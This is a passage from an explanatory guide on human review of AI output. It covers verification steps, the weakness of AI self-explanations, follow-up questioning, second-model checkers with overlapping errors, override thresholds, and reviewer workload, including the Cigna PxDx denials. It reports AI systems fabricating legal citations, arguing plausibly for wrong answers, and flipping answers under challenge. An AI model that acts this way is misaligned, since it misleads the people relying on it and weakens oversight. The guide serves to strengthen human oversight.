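Even a careful reviewer will miss some omissions. Lee, Lam and their co-authors watched six people with food-science experience use their tool and concluded that nobody can verify information that the system didn't retrieve and the user doesn't know. The housing reviewer had the complete rules. If she had received only the paragraph about 2010, she would have needed to know about historic buildings already or ask someone who did. Organisations should therefore give reviewers the whole document, not just the part the AI quoted.

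### When nobody traced the claim

Legal practice shows why step 3 matters. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers over AI-generated filings with fabricated citations or other false authorities. The courts treated these as failures of professional verification, not as excusable errors by a tool. Looking up each case in a legal database would have exposed the ones that did not exist. It would not show whether the AI had misdescribed a real judgment, the same problem as with the pilot report, so someone also has to read the judgment.

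Blanchard and colleagues also describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a chatbot on the airline's website gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same site. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible. An airline can hardly have a person approve every chat message, but its staff can apply step 3 to a sample by asking the chatbot common questions before launch and comparing each answer with the policy page.

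### Why the AI's own explanation is weak evidence

An AI system's explanation of its answer may repeat a mistake in the answer, because both come from the same system. The AI will usually offer an explanation, and reading it is much quicker than reading the source. But if the reviewer had asked why bills fell by 30 per cent, the AI could have written a sensible paragraph about the efficiency of heat pumps even if that figure was wrong.

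A language model can also argue for a wrong answer. For an experiment described below, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and did the same for a wrong answer to each. Nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained no internal contradiction. Kim and colleagues stress that such an explanation gives reasons why the answer would be correct, which may not be how the model arrived at it.

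In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared an explanation with two other aids to checking. They asked 162 members of the public to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, such as where the study took place and what it found. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. The researchers had asked a model to make these wrong answers plausible.

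Each participant had one aid. A third could open and search the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, chosen by a conventional keyword search. The rest saw a language model's explanation and were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact, the researchers had instructed the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes argued against wrong answers instead.

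| Aid | Seconds per answer* | Judged correctly | Accepted | Wrong answers caught† | Right answers rejected† |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

*Correct judgements only. †Calculated from the two columns before them, on the assumption that exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong.

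The catch rate in the table is (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. For the explanation group, that is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.40. Irons and colleagues confirm that this group was significantly worse at recognising wrong answers than either of the others.

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ reliably. A manager who looked only at accuracy and speed would probably choose the explanation, which took little more than half as long as the full article, but reviewers would then let through more than twice as many errors. Participants were just as confident in their judgements with the explanation as with the article, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

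Participants who got the explanation did not have the article, so the experiment tested an explanation only as a replacement for the source. They might have done better with both. The participants were also lay people with no stake in the result. A professional who has to sign the data may be harder to persuade.

The three paragraphs were a good compromise, but participants who used them rejected about one in six right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm those answers. The differences between the aids were small for simple facts such as a location. For lists and summaries, people with the full article judged more accurately than those with the explanation. They also judged more accurately than those with the paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance.

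The keyword search also used the AI's answer as part of the query, so it is good at finding text about what the answer contains but may well miss text about what the answer leaves out. A search for "grant" and "before 2010" could easily return the sentence on eligibility without the list of exclusions. A reviewer can use retrieved passages for step 3 but needs the document itself for step 6.

### Sources help people who open them

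Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources together. Their 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with the help of an invented AI called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered each question correctly, which is why participants often found the wrong answer more convincing than the right one.

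| What came with the answer | Followed Theta when it was right | Followed Theta when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation made people more likely to follow Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but did not cancel the explanation's effect. When participants had sources, adding an explanation raised the share who followed a wrong answer from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent.

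Explanations may still be worthwhile for someone who only wants an answer. If Theta had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered about 72 per cent of questions correctly with an explanation and 69 per cent with sources. But a reviewer's job is to catch the wrong answers, and sources were better for that.

But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. Clicking also roughly doubled the time they spent on a question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes.

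Among participants who clicked a link, 63 per cent still gave the wrong answer. The links led to real, relevant and generally accurate pages, but participants could have skimmed a long page and missed the sentence that settled the question. Including links also made people more confident. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 without links and 5.43 with them. References may therefore reassure a reviewer who never opens them. Recording the supporting sentence and its page number for each marked claim makes it harder to assume that a claim has been checked just because it has a link.

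Explanations did help in one way, because some contradicted themselves. Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, 69.7 per cent of participants followed it, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. Still, most participants followed an answer that they could have refuted with a single division. A reviewer should test the claims in an explanation, including by recomputing its figures, and not count the explanation as support for the answer.

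### Asking the AI follow-up questions

A reviewer with doubts can also question the AI. In comments to IT Brew, Aman Mahapatra recommended questions such as "What's the second most likely cause?" and "What evidence are you not weighing?" These are better than asking whether the AI is sure, because the answers give the reviewer something to investigate.

The little evidence on such questions is discouraging. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. The participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or why the answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, they gave the same final answer. In the other three, they replaced a wrong answer with a right one, but in two of those ChatGPT had simply given the right answer the second time.

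Participants' confidence changed much more often than their answers did, rising in 19 cases and falling in eight. Some felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated itself, although an AI system can repeat the same mistake every time it is asked. The study was tiny, and ChatGPT's first response had been right in 34 of the 48 original cases, so there were few mistakes to correct. Still, the study suggests that a conversation with the AI can make reviewers more confident without improving their answers.

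A changed answer is not much more informative. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which language models often changed their answers when someone challenged them or merely asked again. If the housing reviewer writes "I think the cost is wrong" and the AI apologises and offers $195,000, she has a second wrong figure. Mahapatra's question about the second most likely cause has a similar limitation. It implies there is another cause, so the AI will probably name one even if its first answer was right.

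The questions are most useful when the reviewer can check the answer against something outside the conversation. If the reviewer asks what evidence the AI had not weighed, it might reply that the grant could exclude certain types of building. Reading the exclusions would take a few minutes and would show whether the condition is real or the AI invented it. In either case, the reply is a new claim, and the reviewer checks it using the same steps as for the others.

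Contradictions between replies can also show a reviewer what to check. One of Kim and colleagues' participants wanted to know whether Tesla had introduced its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed, checked the individual facts over three more rounds and reached the right answer. In ordinary work, it would be quicker to open a reliable source after the first contradiction.

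### A second model as checker

If an AI is poor at checking itself, another company's model can check its output, but this is less useful if the two models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that different models' mistakes overlap, and that the overlap is greater among more capable models.

Measuring this requires some care, because two accurate models will agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose that two models each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. By chance, both will be right on 81 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent. An established measure called error consistency compares this with the agreement that researchers actually observe:

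**k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)**

If the models agree on 91 per cent of the questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 means they are always right or wrong together. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to also account for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. They applied it to the results of 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers.

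The researchers also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers as right or wrong. The judges accepted more answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model got 51 per cent right on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model got 41 per cent.

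These models are well behind today's, and multiple-choice tests are very different from briefings. The judges also had no reference answers, so they had to rely on memory. A checker given both the grant rules and the briefing can compare them, so it is more likely to find a discrepancy than one relying on memory alone.

Yet in a randomised trial from 2026, signals from other models did help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 physicians who assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half the physicians, the control group, saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light based on the average confidence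 of three models. According to the trial's registered plan, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Red meant that their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above that but below 100 per cent, and green that all three were completely confident.

Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval excludes zero but includes benefits too small to matter much. The same physicians received both the accuracy notice and the traffic light, so the trial can't separate their effects.

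The result is compatible with Goel and colleagues' finding, partly because people had planted the trial's errors, so there was no particular reason to expect the three models to share them. When a model makes a mistake itself, other models are more likely to judge it correct. The trial did not test the traffic light on such mistakes.

Shared errors also reduce a checker's value without removing it. Here are the two 90 per cent models again, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions:

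| Result | Unrelated errors (k = 0) | Overlapping errors (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
| Only the first wrong | 90 | 45 |
| Only the second wrong | 90 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |

When the two models' errors overlap, the models disagree on 90 of the 1,000 questions, and the first model is wrong on half of those. Checking those 90 closely is a good use of a reviewer's time, since only one in ten of the first model's answers is wrong overall. But 55 of the 910 answers on which the models agree are also wrong, so a reviewer who approved all 910 would miss more than half of the first model's errors. If the models' errors were unrelated, the reviewer would miss only ten.

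The physicians did not have to follow the traffic light, but they could use a warning as a reason to think harder about a case. A second model can likewise show a reviewer where to look first. For the housing briefing, the reviewer could give a different model the pilot report, the quote, the full grant rules and a description of both buildings, and ask it to list unsupported claims and missing exceptions. It might well find the exclusion of historic buildings. Even if it found nothing, she would still have to read the exclusions herself, because both models may have missed the same line.

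## Approving, correcting, rejecting or escalating

The reviewer has checked the heat-pump briefing and must now approve, correct, reject or escalate it. Correcting and rejecting are both overrides, but they suit different faults.

| Choice | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence supports every claim on which the decision depends | The reviewer mistakes a lack of obvious faults for support |
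| Correct | The reviewer knows what is wrong and can show what is right | The correction contains a new error or contradicts the rest |
| Reject | The fault runs through the whole output, or the reviewer can't tell what the right answer is | Nobody does the task again, or the AI repeats the error |
| Escalate | Somebody else has the expertise, time or authority to settle the matter | That person knows no more than the reviewer |

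A single output can call for several of these responses. The housing reviewer can correct the project's cost and the figure for tenants' bills, and delete the study she couldn't find. But the correct cost, $248,000, is over budget, so she has to reject the recommendation to approve the project. The association could still replace the boilers in the larger building alone, for $140,000. The board has to decide whether to do that, so she escalates the question.

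A correction needs checking too, because nobody has reviewed the new text. If she changed the cost but left in the claim that the project is within budget, the briefing would contradict itself. When an output is based on the wrong document, rejecting it is usually quicker than repairing it line by line. Somebody then has to do the task by hand or give the AI better material, since the AI may well repeat the mistake in different words if it works from the same material.

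### How much doubt is enough

Reviewers often have to decide before they are certain. Aman Mahapatra's question about the "blast radius" of an error, from the IT Brew interviews, helps them judge how much doubt is enough to withhold approval. The blast radius of an error in AI output is how many people or later decisions it would reach, and how much harm it would do before somebody stopped it. If a discount code is wrong, the blast radius is small in an e-mail to one hotel guest and large in a mailing to 50,000. The text is the same and equally likely to be wrong in both cases, but the reviewer should stop the mailing on a much weaker suspicion.

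A short calculation turns this into a threshold. Let *q* be the probability that this particular output is wrong, given everything the reviewer knows. As in the formula for whether reviewing pays at all, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong output and *M* is the cost of overriding a right one. Accepting the output costs *q·L* on average. Overriding it costs *(1 − q)·M* on average, assuming that an override always repairs a wrong output. Overriding is cheaper when *q·L* is greater than *(1 − q)·M*, which is the same as

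**q > M ÷ (L + M)**

With *L* at $500 and *M* at $100, the threshold is 100 ÷ 600, or 16.7 per cent. An output with a one in six chance of being wrong therefore meets the threshold, even though it is probably right.

| Loss from a missed error (*L*) | Cost of a wrongful override (*M*) | Override if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $500 | 83.3% |
| $100 | $100 | 50.0% |
| $500 | $100 | 16.7% |
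| $2,000 | $100 | 4.8% |

The economics paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to medical diagnosis. A radiologist should report a disease when the odds that the patient has it exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case.

The harder part is estimating *q*, because a feeling that something is off doesn't come with a percentage. Its meaning depends on how often the AI is wrong to begin with. Suppose a reviewer feels doubt about 60 per cent of wrong outputs and 5 per cent of right ones:

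| Of 1,000 outputs | If 4% are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and doubted | 24 | 6 |
| Right but doubted | 48 | 49.5 |
| Chance that a doubted output is wrong | 33% | 11% |

If 4 per cent of outputs are wrong, the chance that a doubted output is wrong is well above the threshold of 16.7 per cent, so the reviewer should override or escalate unless a quick check settles the matter. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the same doubt from the same reviewer isn't enough for an override, and the reviewer should check further. Accepting these doubted outputs would cost $54 each on average, so a few more minutes of checking are easily worth it.

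Suppose the reviewer makes a further check by looking for a passage that supports the doubted claim. The reviewer finds no such passage for 80 per cent of the doubted outputs that are wrong and 10 per cent of those that are right. If the passage is missing, the chance of an error rises from 11 to about 49 per cent, and the reviewer should override the output. If the reviewer finds it, the chance falls to under 3 per cent, and the reviewer can approve the output.

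Reviewers won't do this arithmetic for every invoice, so a manager can do it once for each type of output and give them a plain rule, such as "hold any payment over $2,000 if you have a specific doubt". The manager should update the rule when the AI's error rate changes.

### When somebody else should decide

The threshold is right only if an override repairs the error and the repair takes no work. A reviewer may sense that a translation of a safety manual is wrong without knowing the language well enough to correct it. If that reviewer's overrides repair only a quarter of the wrong outputs, accepting a wrong output costs only $125 more than overriding it, instead of $500. The threshold then rises to 100 ÷ 225, or 44 per cent. A doubted output with a 33 per cent chance of being wrong now falls below the threshold, but accepting it would still be expensive, so the reviewer has good reason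 to escalate it.

Suppose an expert can settle such cases for $40 each and always gets them right. Even if the reviewer could repair every error personally, approving a doubted output in the 4 per cent example would cost $167 on average and overriding it $67, so asking the expert would still be cheapest. With these figures, the reviewer should escalate when the chance of an error is between 8 and 60 per cent, approve below that range and override above it. Real experts make mistakes and have queues, which narrows the range.

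A reviewer should escalate a case to someone with the expertise or authority the reviewer lacks. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight shared among several people: an operator monitors individual outputs, a domain expert takes borderline cases, developers study how the system behaves over time, and a compliance officer handles legal and contractual duties. A doubtful clause should go to a lawyer. If the AI has misread dates in five claims this week, the reviewer should correct them and also tell whoever maintains the system, because a claims expert can't stop the AI from repeating the error.

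An escalation rule should also name a person and a deputy to handle each kind of case, and set a deadline for their answer. It should specify what happens in the meantime. Usually the output waits, but if waiting would be harmful, as with an urgent medical referral, the organisation needs a safe default. The reviewer should send the evidence and a specific question, such as "Does this exclusion cover a building that is only partly protected?" If the reviewer only asks "Is this OK?", the expert may rubber-stamp the output too.

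The expert should preferably answer before seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's opinion. In Skitka's flight simulator study, adding a second crew member didn't reduce errors, so a second person won't necessarily catch what the first missed. Nobody seems to have tested this way of escalating, but it follows the principle of forming a judgement first, which matters most for the expert.

### How well people override

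A threshold is useful only if reviewers' doubts are related to actual errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied this in 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges in a large US city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

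It is hard to tell whether the overrides were good, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. A lenient judge may also release riskier people than a strict one without being worse at predicting risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how often the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested. Within a shift, cases reached judges roughly at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everybody with those scores.

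An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69 per cent did worse than a random choice of whom to release. On average, the judges raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. They detained 17 per cent of defendants, yet 15.9 per cent of those they released missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if everybody had been released. The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm.

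The 69 per cent figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points, and an arrest doesn't prove that someone committed an offence. But the results changed little when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. The 2025 journal version by Angelova and colleagues reports the same 90 per cent. The algorithm was a simple points system, and judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so their position was more like an office reviewer's than one might expect.

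Agarwal and colleagues studied how experts combine an AI's predictions with their own opinions by asking 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy by closeness to the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI's confidence was very high or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the AI's confidence was low or the radiologist was confident.

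Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia, and a shadow on the image raises them to 2 to 1. The AI's prediction alone would also raise even odds to 2 to 1. If the two were independent, the combined odds would be 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. But if the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds almost nothing, and the probability stays near 67 per cent.

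People can defer to an AI in some cases and ignore it in others. Radiologists in the mammogram study often followed wrong suggestions, while those in Agarwal and colleagues' study moved towards the AI's predictions, but less than they should have. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the study, also argued for separate roles in an editorial written with the physician Eric Topol and publicised by the radiological society RSNA (2025).

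### Overriding fair advice and following unfair advice

Organisations often appoint a reviewer to stop an AI from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined this practice in a large case study of lending and hiring. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the study in full. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul and colleagues) gives the method and main results.

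The 1,411 participants, human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

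The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they weren't blindly obedient, since they followed neither very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

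The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' review therefore let some unfair advice through and discarded much of the fair advice.

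Gaudeul and colleagues say that participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. But those preferences affected choices about equally with either AI or with no AI, so the AI does not seem to have strengthened people's own bias, though it didn't remove it either. Choosing who is better at sums is also much simpler than hiring somebody, and the participants did not have to answer to colleagues or applicants.

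In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. A summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends such guidelines and giving people data on their own performance and possible biases. For example, a guideline for hiring reviewers could list missing evidence of a required licence as a reason to override and rule out "wouldn't fit in".

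### Recognising people who override well

The best argument for keeping overrides is that some judges did better than the algorithm. They seem to have used relevant information that it lacked. The written reports mentioned things the algorithm did not score, such as signs of mental illness. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about setting money bail, the skilled judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled gave more to demographic factors such as race. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

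Skilled judges are hard to recognise. They overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a judge's override rate is a poor guide to the quality of the overrides. Years of experience, a law degree and work as a prosecutor didn't predict skill either. Former police officers were less likely to be among the skilled judges, but the comparison covered so many characteristics that one such link could easily be chance.

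Past results were more informative. For the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half of the period, performance in the first half correlated at 0.64 with performance in the second, after adjusting for statistical noise. An organisation should therefore look at how a reviewer's earlier overrides turned out, and collect enough of them to tell skill from luck. It may then let some reviewers override freely and ask others to get a colleague's agreement first, if this doesn't discourage them from raising doubts.

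A reviewer can also test a single override by naming the fact behind it. With a risk score, this should usually be relevant information that the algorithm didn't have. With a language model, it may equally be something the model misread in the documents, such as the start date of the cover, which Ben found on the policy certificate. If the reviewer can't name a fact, the doubt may still be a good reason to check further or escalate, but a weak reason to override.

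Reviewers should be especially wary of letting recent events sway their decisions. The less skilled judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, though that arrest had almost no bearing on the next defendant's risk. A claims reviewer who paid a forged claim on Monday may likewise be too quick to suspect forgery on Tuesday.

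### What to record

Good records make it possible to compare overrides with their results, and they should cover approvals too. If reviewers must give a reason only when they override, approving takes less effort, and it can also feel safer. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. One explanation that fits the results is that judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the decision.

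Scrutinising reviewers more closely may not help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and went back to normal soon afterwards, with little change in defendants' misconduct. The costs in the threshold formula should be those to the organisation and the people affected. A reviewer who fears blame may instead base them on the blame they expect, and so treat a mistaken override as far worse than a mistaken approval, which they can blame on the computer.

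The record should therefore contain the reviewer's own view, the evidence checked, the decision and the reason for it, whichever way it went. Ben's two insurance claims would look like this:

| | Claim 1: override | Claim 2: agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Own view, before seeing the AI's | Pay; fairly sure | Pay |
| AI's recommendation | Refuse: illness began before cover | Refuse: diagnosis before booking |
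| Evidence checked | Start date on the policy certificate | Date on the doctor's letter; exclusion in the policy |
| Decision | Pay | Refuse |
| Reason | Cover began on 20 April; the AI used the travel date | The letter is from March, before the booking |

"The AI's assessment seems reasonable" would not be an adequate reason for the second claim, because Ben could have written it without opening the letter. A reason should mention something that a colleague could look up. The software should timestamp and lock the first view so that nobody can change it later to match the decision. If Ben escalates a claim, the record should also include his question, the answer and who gave it.

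The records from pretrial officers in Angelova and colleagues' study show what a manager can learn from such entries. The officers could recommend overriding the algorithm in specific situations, with a supervisor's approval, and could note aggravating factors that the algorithm didn't use. They recommended an override in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always in favour of a harsher outcome. They may have had good reasons, but a manager who sees this pattern should ask whether the officers look as carefully for reasons to be lenient.

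Writing all this down for every output would take time reviewers need for checking. A full record makes sense for high-stakes decisions, every escalation and a random sample of the rest. For a recurring $40 bill, a note such as "amount matches the purchase order" is enough.

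## Giving reviewers time, information and authority

Ben, the invented insurance reviewer, might need eight minutes per claim to decide first, open the policy certificate and record a reason. If the insurer gives him 300 claims in a seven-hour day, he has 84 seconds for each. At that pace, he doesn't have time to apply what he knows to most of the claims.

Excessive workload is the most obvious reason a competent reviewer might approve outputs without properly checking them. The same can happen if errors are so rare that the reviewer's attention drifts, if objecting requires filling out a form while approving takes one click, if the reviewer can't get the evidence needed to check an output, or if delaying an output gets the reviewer into trouble.

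### Cigna's claim denials

Several of these conditions appear in a case that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023. According to internal documents, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, checked whether the test or treatment on each claim was on a list of those that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system flagged the claim for denial, and a doctor signed the denials in batches. PxDx was much simpler than today's AI systems, but the doctors were in the same position as a reviewer of AI output.

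Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. One Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, or roughly 3,000 per working day. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. Cigna also sent them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

Former executives said that denying a claim in the usual way, with a nurse and a doctor examining it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and expected to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That saving, about $135 per claim, was less than a proper review would have cost, so it depended on not examining the claims individually.

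Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. One patient appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but seven months after the test an outside doctor read the patient's record and found the test was justified. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so the number of successful appeals would be a poor guide to the number of errors.

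Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. The company added that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, in a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

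Patients sued Cigna in 2023. The company's formal answer to their complaint (Cigna, 2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In spring 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed three plaintiffs' claims because, according to Cigna, the system had not evaluated their cases. By late August 2026, two plaintiffs remained, and the two sides were still gathering evidence and asked the court for more time (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). No court had decided whether the reviews were lawful.

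### How many items fit into a day

A manager can work out how many outputs a reviewer can check properly:

**items per day = minutes available ÷ (minutes per check + share needing repair × minutes per repair)**

Suppose a reviewer has five hours a day to review AI outputs, after breaks, meetings and other duties. A proper check takes six minutes, and 5 per cent of outputs need a correction or escalation that takes another 30 minutes. The average output then takes 7.5 minutes, so the reviewer can handle 40 a day.

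| Outputs per day | Reviewer hours needed | Reviewers needed | Time per output with one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 7.5 minutes |
| 100 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 3 minutes |
| 500 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 36 seconds |

The manager should get the six-minute figure by timing careful reviewers on outputs that include some wrong ones. The average time in last month's log is unreliable because it may reflect rubber-stamping.

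The target should also be below forty because outputs don't arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is *t·u ÷ (1 − u)*, where *t* is the average time per output and *u* is the share of the reviewer's time spent reviewing. With 32 outputs a day, the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time and the average wait is 30 minutes. With 38, those figures rise to 95 per cent and nearly two and a half hours. Colleagues start asking where their documents are, and the easiest way for the reviewer to shorten the queue is to check less.

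If reviewers have more outputs than they can check, the organisation can produce fewer, appoint more reviewers, or make each check quicker, for example by showing the relevant page of the contract beside the summary. It can also move reversible, low-stakes outputs to a sampled audit. Telling reviewers to hurry doesn't solve the problem. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with a time limit were about a third as likely to get a puzzle right after consulting an AI that gave a wrong answer.

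Many organisations seem to plan only for the time AI saves. Tate and Yang's comment piece *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, from Victoria University of Wellington, describes employees who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on subjects they don't know well. An expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it. Tate and Yang say the drafter used to do about 80 per cent of the work and the reviewer 20 per cent, but these shares have now reversed.

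If one such report takes 30 minutes to generate and four hours to review, an employee who generates reports for an eight-hour day produces 16 of them, a day's work for eight reviewers. Tate and Yang report that reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up. They also describe burnout and high turnover among experts, whose more junior replacements may trust the AI more readily. Their account, which draws on an industry panel and conversations with organisations, explains how overload can build up but doesn't measure how common it is.

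### When errors become rare

A reviewer with plenty of time can still stop noticing errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people become less vigilant when the system they monitor rarely fails. It calls this well documented but gives no figures. Psychologists have found a similar effect in visual search, where people scanning cluttered images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

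A reviewer who checks 40 outputs a day encounters eight errors a week if 4 per cent of the outputs are wrong, but only about one every 25 working days if one in 1,000 is wrong. At the lower rate, even a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors could go two months between catches. With each day that passes without a catch, the reviewer has more reason to believe that looking closely is a waste of time.

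Review can therefore weaken as the AI improves. The share of outputs that are wrong and get past the reviewer is *p·(1 − s)*, where *p* is the AI's error rate and *s* the catch rate. Here are some invented figures:

| AI's error rate | Catch rate | Errors that get through per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
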